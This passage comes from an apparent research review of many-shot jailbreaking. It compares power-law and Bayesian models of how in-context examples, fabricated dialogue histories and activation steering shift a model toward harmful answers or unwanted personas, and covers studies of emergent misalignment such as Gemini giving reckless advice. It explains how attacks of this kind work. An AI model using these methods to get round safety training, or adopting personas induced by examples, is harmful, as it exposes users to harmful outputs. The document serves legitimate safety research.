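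| Formula | Small models, fitted to the whole curve | Small models, forecast from the first 5% of the curve | Seven released models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

When fitted to the whole curve, the formulas had nearly the same error, and most of the differences on the released models were not statistically significant. The error depended far more on the model than on the formula. With the plain power law, it was 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 percent for Gemma 2B. When the formulas were fitted only to the start of the curve and used to predict the rest, the bounded law had nearly twice the error of the plain one, as one would expect from a formula with more constants than the early points can determine.

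Ackerman and Panickssery note that a fitted power law can be extended to estimate how a model would respond to more shots than its context window can hold. But formulas that fit equally well can make quite different forecasts, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula.

Arora and colleagues also argue that the toy network must be wrong about the real mechanism, because it predicts a plain power law while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because their own results show only a small advantage for the curves that level off, and the averaging argument was never meant to hold for small n. One of the two toy mechanisms also already levels off at small n, since the start token's share of attention, s/(n + s), equals (1 + n/s)^(−1), which is to a first approximation a bounded power law with a slope of 1.

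All these formulas describe averages over many questions, and an average can follow a curve that no single question follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a clear case of this with repeated attempts at a problem, rather than added examples in a prompt. On each problem, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The negative log of the average success rate across problems fell as a power law, because the set included a tail of very hard problems.

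Something similar could happen with shots. Suppose each question's NLL fell exponentially, by a fixed percentage per example, and the percentage varied between questions. If the rates of decline followed a gamma distribution (a standard family of skewed distributions for positive quantities), the average over questions would be exactly a bounded power law. The late part of the curve would then reflect the few questions on which the model is slow to change its default answer, since it would have changed its answers to most questions much earlier. The averages in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* can't distinguish this from a power law that holds for every question.

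### Does the slope depend on model size?

Anil and colleagues compare models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability and had steeper slopes. The researchers treat this as a warning because it suggests that many-shot conditioning will become more effective as models grow.

An appendix proposes what it calls a double scaling law, which covers the number of shots and the size of the model in one formula:

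NLL(n, N) = A (1 + n/m)^(−α) + B (1 + N/M)^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, and the other six letters are constants to fit. The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces the floor K with a quantity that shrinks as the model grows. Since α doesn't depend on N, models of every size learn from examples at the same rate, and a larger model has a lower curve. One can then calculate how many extra shots a smaller model needs to match a larger one.

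The power law fitted the results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It did not hold for the psychopathy questionnaire, and the appendix does not settle why.

A plausible explanation is that the effect of model size on the floor depends on the kind of answer required. On a mathematics problem, a small model stays unsure however many solved problems it sees, so its floor is high and a larger model's is lower. On a yes/no question about character, models of every size become nearly certain, so the floor is near zero for all of them. The double law would then predict nearly identical curves for small and large models. But the larger models became nearly certain with fewer shots, so size must affect something other than the floor.

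Some of the reported steepening could still be an artefact of fitting. Take two invented models, both with C = 8 and α = 0.5, one with a floor of 0 and the other with a floor of 2. At 16 shots, the first has an NLL of 2 and a steepness of 0.5 on a log-log chart, while the second has an NLL of 4 and a steepness of 0.25. Straight-line fits would suggest that the first model learned faster from examples, although α is the same for both. If larger models have lower floors, as in the double law, straight-line fits will make them look like faster learners. The paper doesn't publish the fitted constants that would show how much of the effect this explains.

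If α rises with model size, small increases matter a lot. In the invented example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the number of shots needed to reach an NLL of 1, from 64 to 32. If only the floor changes, large and small models should shift on yes/no traits at about the same number of shots. The evidence on traits favours a real effect of size. In the tests by Bigelow and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-70B took up the traits well before the 8-billion-parameter version did. But one pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and these two also differ in ways other than size.

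A newer study, *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect of model size depends on what the context contains. The researchers put one short piece of text before a factual question, such as one about the capital of Germany, and measured how much the text raised the model's score for a wrong answer. They used base models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. When the text was a false statement that contradicted the right answer, the increase shrank from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the text was an unrelated word, the increase grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends followed power laws in model size and appeared again in a second family of models.

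Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know, and also more inclined to reproduce arbitrary material. Given hundreds of answers in another character's voice, a larger model might pick up the pattern faster, or it might resist the pattern because it has learned the default assistant's behavior more firmly. The study doesn't show which, since it used no question-and-answer examples and no chat models.

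### Where more examples stop helping

In every version of the formula, the NLL keeps falling as shots are added, but more and more slowly. Later work on harmless tasks shows that performance doesn't always keep improving. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested two Gemini models on algebra problems with varying numbers of examples. Their results levelled off at about 10 shots and mostly got worse beyond 50.

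Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried much longer prompts in *AdapShot*. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly matched the correct one on tests of grammar (CoLA), of whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and of mathematics (GSM8K and MathQA). A dash means the computer ran out of memory.

| Shots | CoLA | QNLI | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 20 | 46 | 1 |
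| 8 | 48 | 54 | 31 | 35 |
| 256 | 49 | 78 | 45 | 48 |
| 512 | 54 | 77 | 58 | 23 |
| 1,024 | 55 | 67 | – | – |

The effect of adding examples varies by task. Between 256 and 512 shots, the score on one mathematics test rose by 13 points, while the score on the other fell by more than half. Early examples probably help in part by showing the model what form its answers should take. CoLA and QNLI are two-way choices, so guessing should give about 50 percent. The model's scores of 17 and 20 with no examples probably understate its ability because it gave its answers in the wrong form.

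*MIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can infer a rule from examples, examined why the gains from more examples run out. It compared prompts of equal length, some containing only different examples and others starting from 16 examples and repeating one or all of them. If new examples add information, the varied prompts should do better, and their advantage should grow with length. For most of the five models tested, the advantage grew at first but shrank beyond 512 shots. It shrank even for a Gemini model with a context window of two million tokens, so a lack of space can't be the cause. *MIR-Bench* concludes that models can still find the useful examples but get distracted when they have to combine too many.

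Results can also be erratic with very few examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics with zero to eight examples. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, at 0.91, and dropped to 0.64 with two. Part of the problem was the scoring program, which at first failed to recognise many of the larger model's correct replies. The corrected scores still rise and fall, but they come from one small test.

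These findings don't directly contradict the power law, because they measure accuracy, while the law describes the probability of one particular answer. Solving a mathematics problem takes ability that examples may not supply, and a long prompt can reduce accuracy. A persona shift needs no new ability, so it may keep growing as the prompt gets longer, even after accuracy on hard tasks has peaked.

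The data behind the formulas also exclude the lengths at which the formulas are most likely to fail. Arora and colleagues saw many models degrade near the end of their context windows, and they fitted their curves only to the first 90 percent of each window. Anil and colleagues saw no decline in unwanted answers up to their longest prompts, which held a few hundred examples. Extending the invented curve to the 10,000 or so short exchanges that fit in a million-token window gives the unwanted answer a probability of 92 percent, but none of these experiments tested a persona at anything like that length.

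## Examples as evidence about which character is speaking

The power law describes how quickly an unwanted answer becomes more likely as examples are added, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred examples can displace a character that developers trained into the weights. One explanation is that the examples are evidence about which character is speaking. Each example exchange is more typical of some characters the model can play than of others, and the model's answers move towards the character that best fits the text.

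Bayes' rule describes how such evidence adds up. For the gruff replies about the harbour town, suppose the odds that the speaker is a gruff local rather than the default assistant start at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that the local is ten times as likely as the assistant to give each sample reply. One example raises the odds to 1 to 100, three make them even, and six raise them to 1,000 to 1.

The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are easier to work with because multiplying the odds by ten adds 2.3 to the log-odds. In the worked example, the log-odds start at −6.9, reach zero (even chances) after three examples, and reach +6.9 after six. This works even if the network doesn't weigh evidence deliberately, as long as its probabilities change as if it did.

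### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that some part of a model reliably shows, however rare training has made it. They split the model's probability for any text into two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved with regard to a trait such as politeness:

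P(text) = w P₋(text) + (1 − w) P₊(text)

The starting weight w is the share of the ill-behaved component when the context is empty. Training pushes w down, but not to exactly zero. As text accumulates, the share changes. After a text s it is

1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w) × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

If s is far more probable under the ill-behaved component, the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s) is nearly zero, so the share is close to 1 even if w was tiny.

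The remaining step is to show that such a text exists and how long it must be. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence written by the ill-behaved component has, on average, a log-ratio of at least d between its probability under that component and its probability under the other. The average log-ratio for texts of n such sentences is then at least dn. At least one text must reach this average, and putting it in the context raises the log-odds of the ill-behaved component by dn or more.

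They also rate every sentence from −1 to +1 on the trait, and measure a model's behaviour by the average rating of the next sentence it would write. This average comes within a margin ε of the ill-behaved component's own average once the text has

n = (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

sentences. The starting weight enters only through its logarithm, so making a behaviour much rarer buys little protection. For agreeableness and opposition to immigration in Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated ln(1/w) at between 18 and 30 and d at between 5 and 20. A value of 18 corresponds to a starting weight of about one in 66 million. With ε at 0.1, these ranges give prompts of between one and seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer still would add fewer than three.

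Two common safeguards increase the prompt length required but don't change the conclusion. If the developer puts a protective text at the start of the context, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the developer samples several replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so choosing the best of 100 replies adds less than one sentence when d is 5 or more.

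### What the theorem takes for granted

The split into two components assumes little, because one can write any probability distribution as a weighted sum of two others. The conditions on the components are more demanding. The ill-behaved one must stay ill-behaved whatever text comes before, and it must remain distinguishable from the other at any length. A model that produces one rude sentence in a million replies need not contain a consistently rude component, so the theorem does not cover every behaviour with a non-zero probability.

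The result also depends on assuming a minimum gap d. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax this assumption and let the gap shrink as a power law with the length of the text. Suppose the nth sentence adds d/n^δ to the log-odds. If δ is 1 or less, the total grows without limit, though slowly, and a long enough prompt still succeeds. If δ is 2 and d is 1, the total never exceeds about 1.64, so a component whose log-odds start at −6 never takes over. Experiments on real models are needed to find out whether examples keep adding evidence fast enough.

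The proof covers only the next sentence, and only a model whose weights and activations nobody adjusts. It doesn't apply to a separate filter that blocks the model's output. The prompt lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter prompt may be enough.

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of a trait, had the copy write texts of increasing length, and gave those texts to the unmodified chat model. Within a few sentences, the chat model's probabilities came close to those of the copy, and its answers changed too. The fitted values for agreeableness put the turning point, ln(1/w)/d, at about three sentences, close to the observed value. A standard protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

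This supports the mechanism more than the particular numbers, which are averages over ten sampled texts per trait. The researchers also used the same chat model as the well-behaved component when they estimated d and as the whole mixture when they tested whether it converged on the copy.

Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to conversations in which the model writes its own replies. An aligned model will usually refuse at first, and the refusal counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. To outweigh it, the user must supply roughly one and a half to three extra sentences for every sentence of reply, by the paper's estimates. A fabricated history does not need this extra text, because its assistant turns are all evidence for the ill-behaved component.

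### Fitting Bayes' rule to measured curves

Arora and colleagues turned Bayes' rule into a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples, so that they could compare it with the power law. Reduced to one task that matches the examples and one set of alternatives, it reads

p(n) = (ρ₁ H^(un+1) + ρ₂ L^(un+1)) / (ρ₁ H^(un) + ρ₂ L^(un))

The starting weights are ρ₁ for the matching task and ρ₂ for the alternatives. H and L are the probabilities that the matching task and the alternatives give to an example, and u sets how much one example counts. The formula is a weighted average of H and L. The log-odds of the two weights are

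ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + u n ln(H/L)

This is linear in n, as in the theorem. The derivation assumes that the context repeats one example, drawn independently each time. Real shots differ in length and content, and u corrects for this only on average.

The synthetic text for the researchers' small models came from five equally common random processes, so the fitted starting weights should have been equal, and they roughly were. When the researchers fitted the formulas to the first 5 percent of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest with an error of 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the plain power law. An unrestricted version of the Bayesian formula, with 31 constants instead of 16, had an error of 18.2 percent, so the good forecast depended partly on limiting the number of constants.

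Testing on the synthetic text favors the Bayesian formula, because the text comes from exactly the kind of mixture the formula assumes. On the seven released models, the formula's error was 16.3 percent, within half a percentage point of the other three formulas. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule is compatible with how real models behave, but they don't claim to have shown that the models follow it.

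The Bayesian formula has separate constants for how likely a behaviour is at the start and how fast examples bring it out. Researchers used these to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the starting probabilities of harmful answers and of three unwanted personas, but with enough examples, both versions still moved almost all of the probability to the unwanted behaviour.

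Other results complicate the idea that training only changes the starting weights. When Arora and colleagues trained their small models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts, the models' probabilities within each process also changed, and all four formulas fitted worse. Wolf and colleagues estimated that the evidence per sentence was about five times as large in the chat version of Llama 2 13B as in the version without post-training. They conjecture that training with human feedback may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out once the right text appears. Their estimates rely on the fine-tuned stand-in.

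### From Bayes' rule to a formula for personas

Bigelow and colleagues built a simpler formula for the trait questionnaires. Let c be the persona that the examples show, and let c′ stand for everything else. After a context x, Bayes' rule gives

ln (p(c|x)/p(c′|x)) = ln (p(c)/p(c′)) + ln (p(x|c)/p(x|c′))

The first term on the right, b, is the log-odds before any examples. It is negative for a trait that the default assistant rarely shows. The second term is the evidence from the examples.

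To measure the evidence, the researchers use a rule from Goodman and colleagues' (2008) model of how people learn concepts, in which the log-likelihood of a persona falls in proportion to the number of answers that contradict it. All N examples match c and contradict c′, so the log-likelihood of c stays at zero while that of c′ is proportional to −N. The difference between the two grows in proportion to N, and each example adds the same amount.

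Measured curves rise more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that later examples count for less, with the nth one adding A/n^δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1. They call this exponent α, because they take it from the power law for the NLL, but in their final formula it is no longer the slope of the NLL curve. Adding up the contributions of N examples, and replacing the sum with an integral, gives

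A/1^δ + A/2^δ + … + A/N^δ ≈ A N^(1−δ) / (1 − δ)

Writing γ for A/(1 − δ), the log-odds after N examples are

b + γN^(1−δ)

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), an S-shaped function of the log-odds. The paper's first formula for this probability has a minus sign in front of the whole sum, which would make the persona less likely with every example. The final formula has the correct sign.

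The discount for later examples does not follow from Bayes' rule, because an ideal reasoner who took the examples to be independent would count each one in full. But two features of the experiments could make a discount reasonable. Questionnaire items about the same trait overlap, so the hundredth adds little to the first ninety-nine. And c′ contains many characters, not just the default assistant. Four gruff replies largely rule out the friendly assistant, but not a tired receptionist or a parody of a guidebook. As examples accumulate, the remaining alternatives are those that also fit the text, so each new example does less to separate them from the example persona.

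### The crossover point

In an invented case where b = −6, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 + √N. The probability of the persona's answer is then about 0.0025 with no examples, 0.02 after 4, 0.12 after 16, 0.5 after 36 and 0.88 after 64.

The crossover point, N\*, is the number of shots at which the log-odds reach zero. Setting b + γN^(1−δ) to zero and solving for N gives

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−δ))

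In this case the crossover point is 6², or 36 examples. If b rises from −6 to −4, the answer starts out about seven times as likely, and the crossover point falls to 16. If b drops from −6 to −12, the answer starts out about 400 times less likely, but the crossover point rises only to 144, four times as many examples. Halving γ has the same effect on the crossover point as doubling b, because only their ratio matters.

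The exponent has more influence. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 moves the crossover point from 36 shots to 1,296 (6⁴). With no discount (δ = 0), it would be 6 shots.

A larger γ, a smaller δ, or a persona that is less unlikely at the start all bring the crossover point closer, so one measured curve can't show which of these explains why a persona takes hold early. Narcissism took hold later than the other traits in Llama 3.1 8B, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this is because its examples carry a weaker signal. Pushing directly on the model's activations also affected narcissism less than the other traits, which is consistent with that explanation.

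### A push on the activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without adding any text, by altering its activations while it runs, which is called activation steering. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token for questions with the answer that matches a trait, and for questions with the opposite answer. They averaged each set and subtracted the second average from the first to get a steering vector. They then multiplied this vector by a number m and added it to the activations at one layer. A positive m pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative m pushes it away.

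The formula for steering relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a weighted sum of a model's activations gives the log-odds of a concept. If so, adding m copies of the vector changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever text the model is reading. With a as the constant of proportion, the full formula is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−δ) + a·m

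and the crossover point becomes ((−b − a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−δ)). In the invented case, a push with a·m = 2 moves the crossover point from 36 shots to 16, exactly as raising b to −4 does. A push of −2 moves it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's starting belief, because a·m adds to b and does not depend on the examples. This description follows from the algebra, but it doesn't show that the network stores a starting belief. The formula predicts that steering of a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of shots.

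This holds only for moderate steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the S-shaped response to steering held for m between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two questionnaires about nihilism. Stronger steering moved the probability of the trait's answer towards 0.5, even with very long contexts. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

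Another result fits the account poorly. Bigelow and colleagues also built steering vectors from contexts that already held many examples. When scaled to the same length, these vectors had a weaker effect than ordinary ones, though one might expect them to work at least as well if examples and steering change the same quantity. The researchers have no explanation for this.

### How well the formula predicts

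For each trait and model, the researchers combined their 25 shot counts with 29 steering strengths and fitted the four constants a, b, γ and δ to the resulting 725 average probabilities. They then repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicting the averages at those strengths.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured values (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

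| Model and task | Probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five traits | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five traits | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five traits | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits it already tends to show | 0.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The crossover figures are more impressive, because the formula had to predict the boundary between two kinds of behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it. They also support the idea that the effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale. If steering had multiplied the effect of each example, for instance, a formula that adds the two would have made systematic errors.

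The test is easier than it might seem, though. Most of the hidden steering strengths lay between others used in the fit, and every fit included all 25 shot counts, so the researchers didn't test whether the formula can forecast what happens after 128 shots from what happens after 32. Many S-shaped curves that start near 0 and end near 1 would also correlate strongly with the data, and the evaluation didn't compare the formula with a rival such as the power law.

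Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula describes averages better than raw data, and single contexts may behave quite differently. If each sampled context switches abruptly, but some at 10 shots and others at 60, the average still rises gradually. The fitted δ could then partly reflect variation between contexts rather than a true discount on later examples.

The formula also allows only two characters. It worked on the sentiment task, which has three labels, because the researchers treated the whole swapped labelling as one alternative to the normal one. A real conversation might make several personas likely at once, such as a flatterer, a conspiracy theorist and a fictional villain, and one log-odds figure can't show how the probabilities divide between them. The evidence in the table also comes from only four models.

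### Where the Bayesian curve and the power law part

The Bayesian formula and the power law, NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K, can agree closely over the first dozen or so shots. The table compares the invented Bayesian case with the earlier invented power law, which has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Shots | Probability, Bayesian | NLL, Bayesian | Probability, power law | NLL, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
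| 4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 1.8% | 4.00 |
| 16 | 11.9% | 2.13 | 13.5% | 2.00 |
| 36 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 26.4% | 1.33 |
| 64 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 36.8% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 44.9% | 0.80 |
| 256 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 60.7% | 0.50 |

Testing only up to 16 shots would give no reason to prefer either formula. By 64 shots, the Bayesian curve predicts that the persona's answer is more likely than the default, while the power law still predicts that the default is more likely.

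On a log-log chart, the Bayesian curve bends downwards, away from the power law's straight line. Once the persona is likely, the NLL is roughly e^(−log-odds), here e^(6−√N), which falls faster than any fixed power of N. The Bayesian curve's steepness is about 0.24 at 4 shots, 2.2 at 36 and 5 at 100, while the power law's is 0.5 throughout.

A power law with different constants can come much closer to the Bayesian probabilities. With α = 2 and a crossover at 36 shots, it gives 3 percent at 16 shots, 80 percent at 64, 91 percent at 100 and 98.6 percent at 256. On a chart of probabilities, the two curves would have similar shapes. But at 256 shots the NLL is 0.014 for the power law and 0.000045 for the Bayesian formula, a factor of about 300. Arora and colleagues calculated their errors on probabilities, and Bigelow and colleagues calculated their correlations on probabilities too, so neither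 comparison tests the formulas well at high shot counts, where they differ most.

The best published evidence on that region favours the power law. On the psychopathy questionnaire, Anil and colleagues found straight lines for five models on a log-log chart, even where the NLL was very small. But these lines are also averages, which can hide the shape of the individual curves, as in the earlier case of exponential curves. If each question follows the Bayesian curve and γ varies between questions according to a gamma distribution, the average NLL at high N is proportional to

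(1 + θN^(1−δ))^(−k)

where θ and k are constants of the distribution. This becomes a power law with slope k(1 − δ), although the curve for every single question bends downwards.

To separate the formulas, researchers would need the NLL of each yes/no question, not just the average, from the crossover point to a few hundred shots. The useful range may be short. If 1 percent of the items are ambiguous enough for the model to miss the intended answer, the average probability can't rise much above 0.99. In the invented case, the Bayesian curve reaches that level at about 112 shots, and researchers couldn't see any bend after that.

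Steering offers another test, and Bigelow and colleagues already have the measurements for it. In the Bayesian formula, steering that delays the crossover also makes the rise more abrupt. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the doubling of shots centred on the crossover raises the probability by 33 percentage points if the crossover is at 16 shots, 48 points if it is at 36, and 60 points if it is at 64. If steering instead changed only the constant C in a power law with no floor, the curve would shift along the logarithmic axis without changing shape, so the rise would be the same size each time. Fitting both formulas to the data from the 29 steering strengths would show which one describes the models better. Fitting them only to the first 32 shots and predicting the rest up to 128 would test whether either can predict a change of persona before it happens.

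## Imitated answers, an inferred character, or the length of the text

The Bayesian formula describes when a model's answers change, but not what the model has learned from its examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to callous questionnaire answers and to swapped labels on financial news, and it worked for both, even though a labelling scheme is not a character. There are three competing explanations, and more than one may hold for the same model.

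Copying means the model continues the kind of answer it has just read. It may pick up a format, a tone, or a rule such as answering every request. The effect should weaken as questions become less similar to the examples.

If the model infers a character, its answers shift towards those of a speaker who could plausibly have written the examples, and that speaker's traits also appear in answers to unrelated questions. This should happen only if the examples fit a recognisable speaker. The effect should also depend on whether the text presents the answers as the assistant's own or somebody else's.

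A long text might weaken the effect of post-training regardless of what it contains, because developers may do most of that training on short conversations.

| Test | Copying predicts | An inferred character predicts | Length predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is on a topic missing from the examples | Little effect, unless some example is similar | A full effect, if the examples fit one broad character | A full effect |
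| The same bad answers appear as examples to avoid | A similar effect | Little effect | A similar effect |
| Harmless text replaces the bad examples | No effect | No shift, or a firmer default assistant | A similar effect |

### Examples on one topic, a question on another

Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 harmful requests about deception after examples from other topics. Examples about discrimination alone failed to elicit harmful answers, but when the examples came from every topic except deception, the model gave harmful answers about as often as it did after examples about deception. The results were similar for most of the other topics, and the team that repeated the work on HarmBench also found that variety among the examples mattered.

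This counts against length as the main cause, because the narrow and varied prompts held the same numbers of examples and only the varied ones worked. It does less to show whether the model copies answers or infers a character. A model inferring a character might expect a speaker who gives only prejudiced answers to still refuse to help with a scam, but expect one who also helps with violence and illegal goods to probably help with anything. A model that copied from the example most similar to the question would produce the same results, because examples on several topics are likely to include one close to a request about deception, while examples about discrimination rarely will. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary how similar the closest example is while keeping the range of topics fixed.

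The broadest rule a model could copy is that the assistant does whatever the user asks. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, in which an assistant answers an ordinary question. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, both kinds should reduce refusals equally. They put 4 to 128 examples before each of 1,404 harmful requests, varied the harmful share from none to all, and used a classifier to count refusals.

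With the total number of examples held fixed, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally answered more requests when a larger share of the examples were harmful. GPT-OSS 20B answered few requests in any condition, but in the longest prompts its rates still differed by more than chance would explain. None of the four models treated the two kinds of example as interchangeable, so the general rule about compliance can't be the whole explanation.

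Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. If the logarithms in their fitted equation are natural, 31 harmless examples halve the odds of a harmful answer in Gemma and cut them by 46 percent in Llama. In OLMo, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and in GPT-OSS the odds rose by about 12 percent. The Gemma and Llama results are the opposite of what the length explanation predicts, because these models refused more often as the text grew longer.

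Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Simple averaging might explain their effect just as well, without involving a persona. In the toy network that Anil and colleagues analysed, an attention head gives every example equal weight, so harmless examples would reduce the share that harmful ones contribute. Dai and Patel also found that the latest examples counted most. Neither equal weighting nor a simple Bayesian account, in which every example is independent evidence, predicts this.

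The researchers also compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, harmless examples made harmful answers more likely, but they no longer did so after direct preference optimisation. The model may have learned from sample answers alone that the assistant goes along with requests, and may have learned to separate helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests only when it also saw rejected answers. This comparison covers only one family of models.

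### Labels and formats

To test how much the speaker labels matter, Anil and colleagues repeated the insult experiment with the user and assistant tags swapped, translated into another language, or replaced with "Question" and "Answer". All three changes shifted the intercept of the NLL curve substantially but barely changed its slope. They also seemed to make insults more likely, possibly because post-training had never covered dialogues with such labels.

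With the tags swapped, the insults come from the speaker labelled as the user, but the slope does not drop. It should have dropped if the model learned only about the holder of the assistant tag, because the insults would then be evidence about somebody else. The model seems to work out from the dialogue who asks and who answers. Anil and colleagues found some support for this inside the network, where the representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real tags over several examples. The familiar tags seem to make the default assistant stronger at the start, while each example has about the same effect under any label.

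This result is compatible with both copying and an inferred character. The experiment could also have missed a moderate change in the slope, because the insults are long free-text answers whose high NLL floor hides much of it.

Dai and Patel provide clearer evidence that models copy surface features. They began every example answer with the same string and checked separately whether the model reproduced the string and whether it complied with the harmful request. Some models reproduced the string even while refusing. Others dropped it whenever they refused, and some complied without adopting the format. A model can therefore imitate the look of an answer without becoming more willing to help, so a test that scores only style may overstate how far a persona has changed.

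### When bad advice spreads to unrelated questions

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then gives bad answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in the context can have the same effect without changing the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety training and the tendency to follow the context, and found that the effect grew when they instructed the model to prioritise the context.

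Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that the prompts in such tests both contain harmful text and end with an open slot for the assistant's next answer, which encourages the model to continue in the same way. They separated these two factors by showing models identical harmful answers in different settings.

Each prompt held eight pieces of bad advice, either about risky investments or about extreme sports. In one version, they appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions. In the other, the same text appeared without the questions, as excerpts from documents to consult. The researchers used ten separate sets of advice for each subject. After each set, the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 64 questions, many of them open-ended and about its values and outlook. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was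 coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

The version with earlier answers led to misaligned replies 30.6 percent of the time for investments and 32.3 percent for sports, against 0.6 and 0.8 percent for the document version. All ten sets showed a gap for both subjects. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so the researchers also looked at only the 35 that were unrelated to money, danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. The rates there were 28.6 and 31.4 percent, against 1.1 and 1.4 percent with documents. Two human raters labelled 320 replies without knowing which version had produced them, with a third to settle disagreements, and found nearly the same gap.

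For example, one question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the bad advice appeared as earlier answers, but it recommended learning the language gradually and finding a community when the same advice appeared as documents. None of the eight answers about investments or sports contains advice on loneliness, so the model can't have copied the content. It could have copied a general recklessness, which is close to picking up a trait.

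Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of one set of eight answers about investments, keeping the advice the same.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| An assistant's answers to earlier questions | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as examples to avoid | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
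| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The examples to avoid have the same question-and-answer pattern as the first row, so a model that simply continued the pattern should have been affected in much the same way. But with these examples, none of the model's 128 replies was misaligned. Length can't explain the differences either, because the harmful text was the same in every row.

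The request to continue doesn't produce misaligned replies by itself. In another test on the strict questions, the researchers replaced the harmful documents with harmless ones of almost exactly the same length and made the same request. None of the replies was misaligned, compared with 54.3 percent after the harmful documents. In Gemini, then, answers to unrelated questions become misaligned when the text both contains bad behaviour and presents it as something to continue.

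If a model infers a character from examples, it should behave much as it does when a developer describes that character. Liu and colleagues tested this with short descriptions of a misaligned persona. The model then gave misaligned replies 69 percent of the time for investments, 42 percent for sports and 33 percent for false beliefs, a third subject in which the examples gave wrong but mostly harmless answers. With harmful documents and a request to continue, the rates were 66, 54 and 33 percent. The similarity fits the character explanation, but it would also arise if the model were only obeying two instructions to behave badly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts many of their results. Instruction-following can't easily explain the first row of the table, though, because nobody asked the model to continue anything there.

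### Whose behaviour the text records

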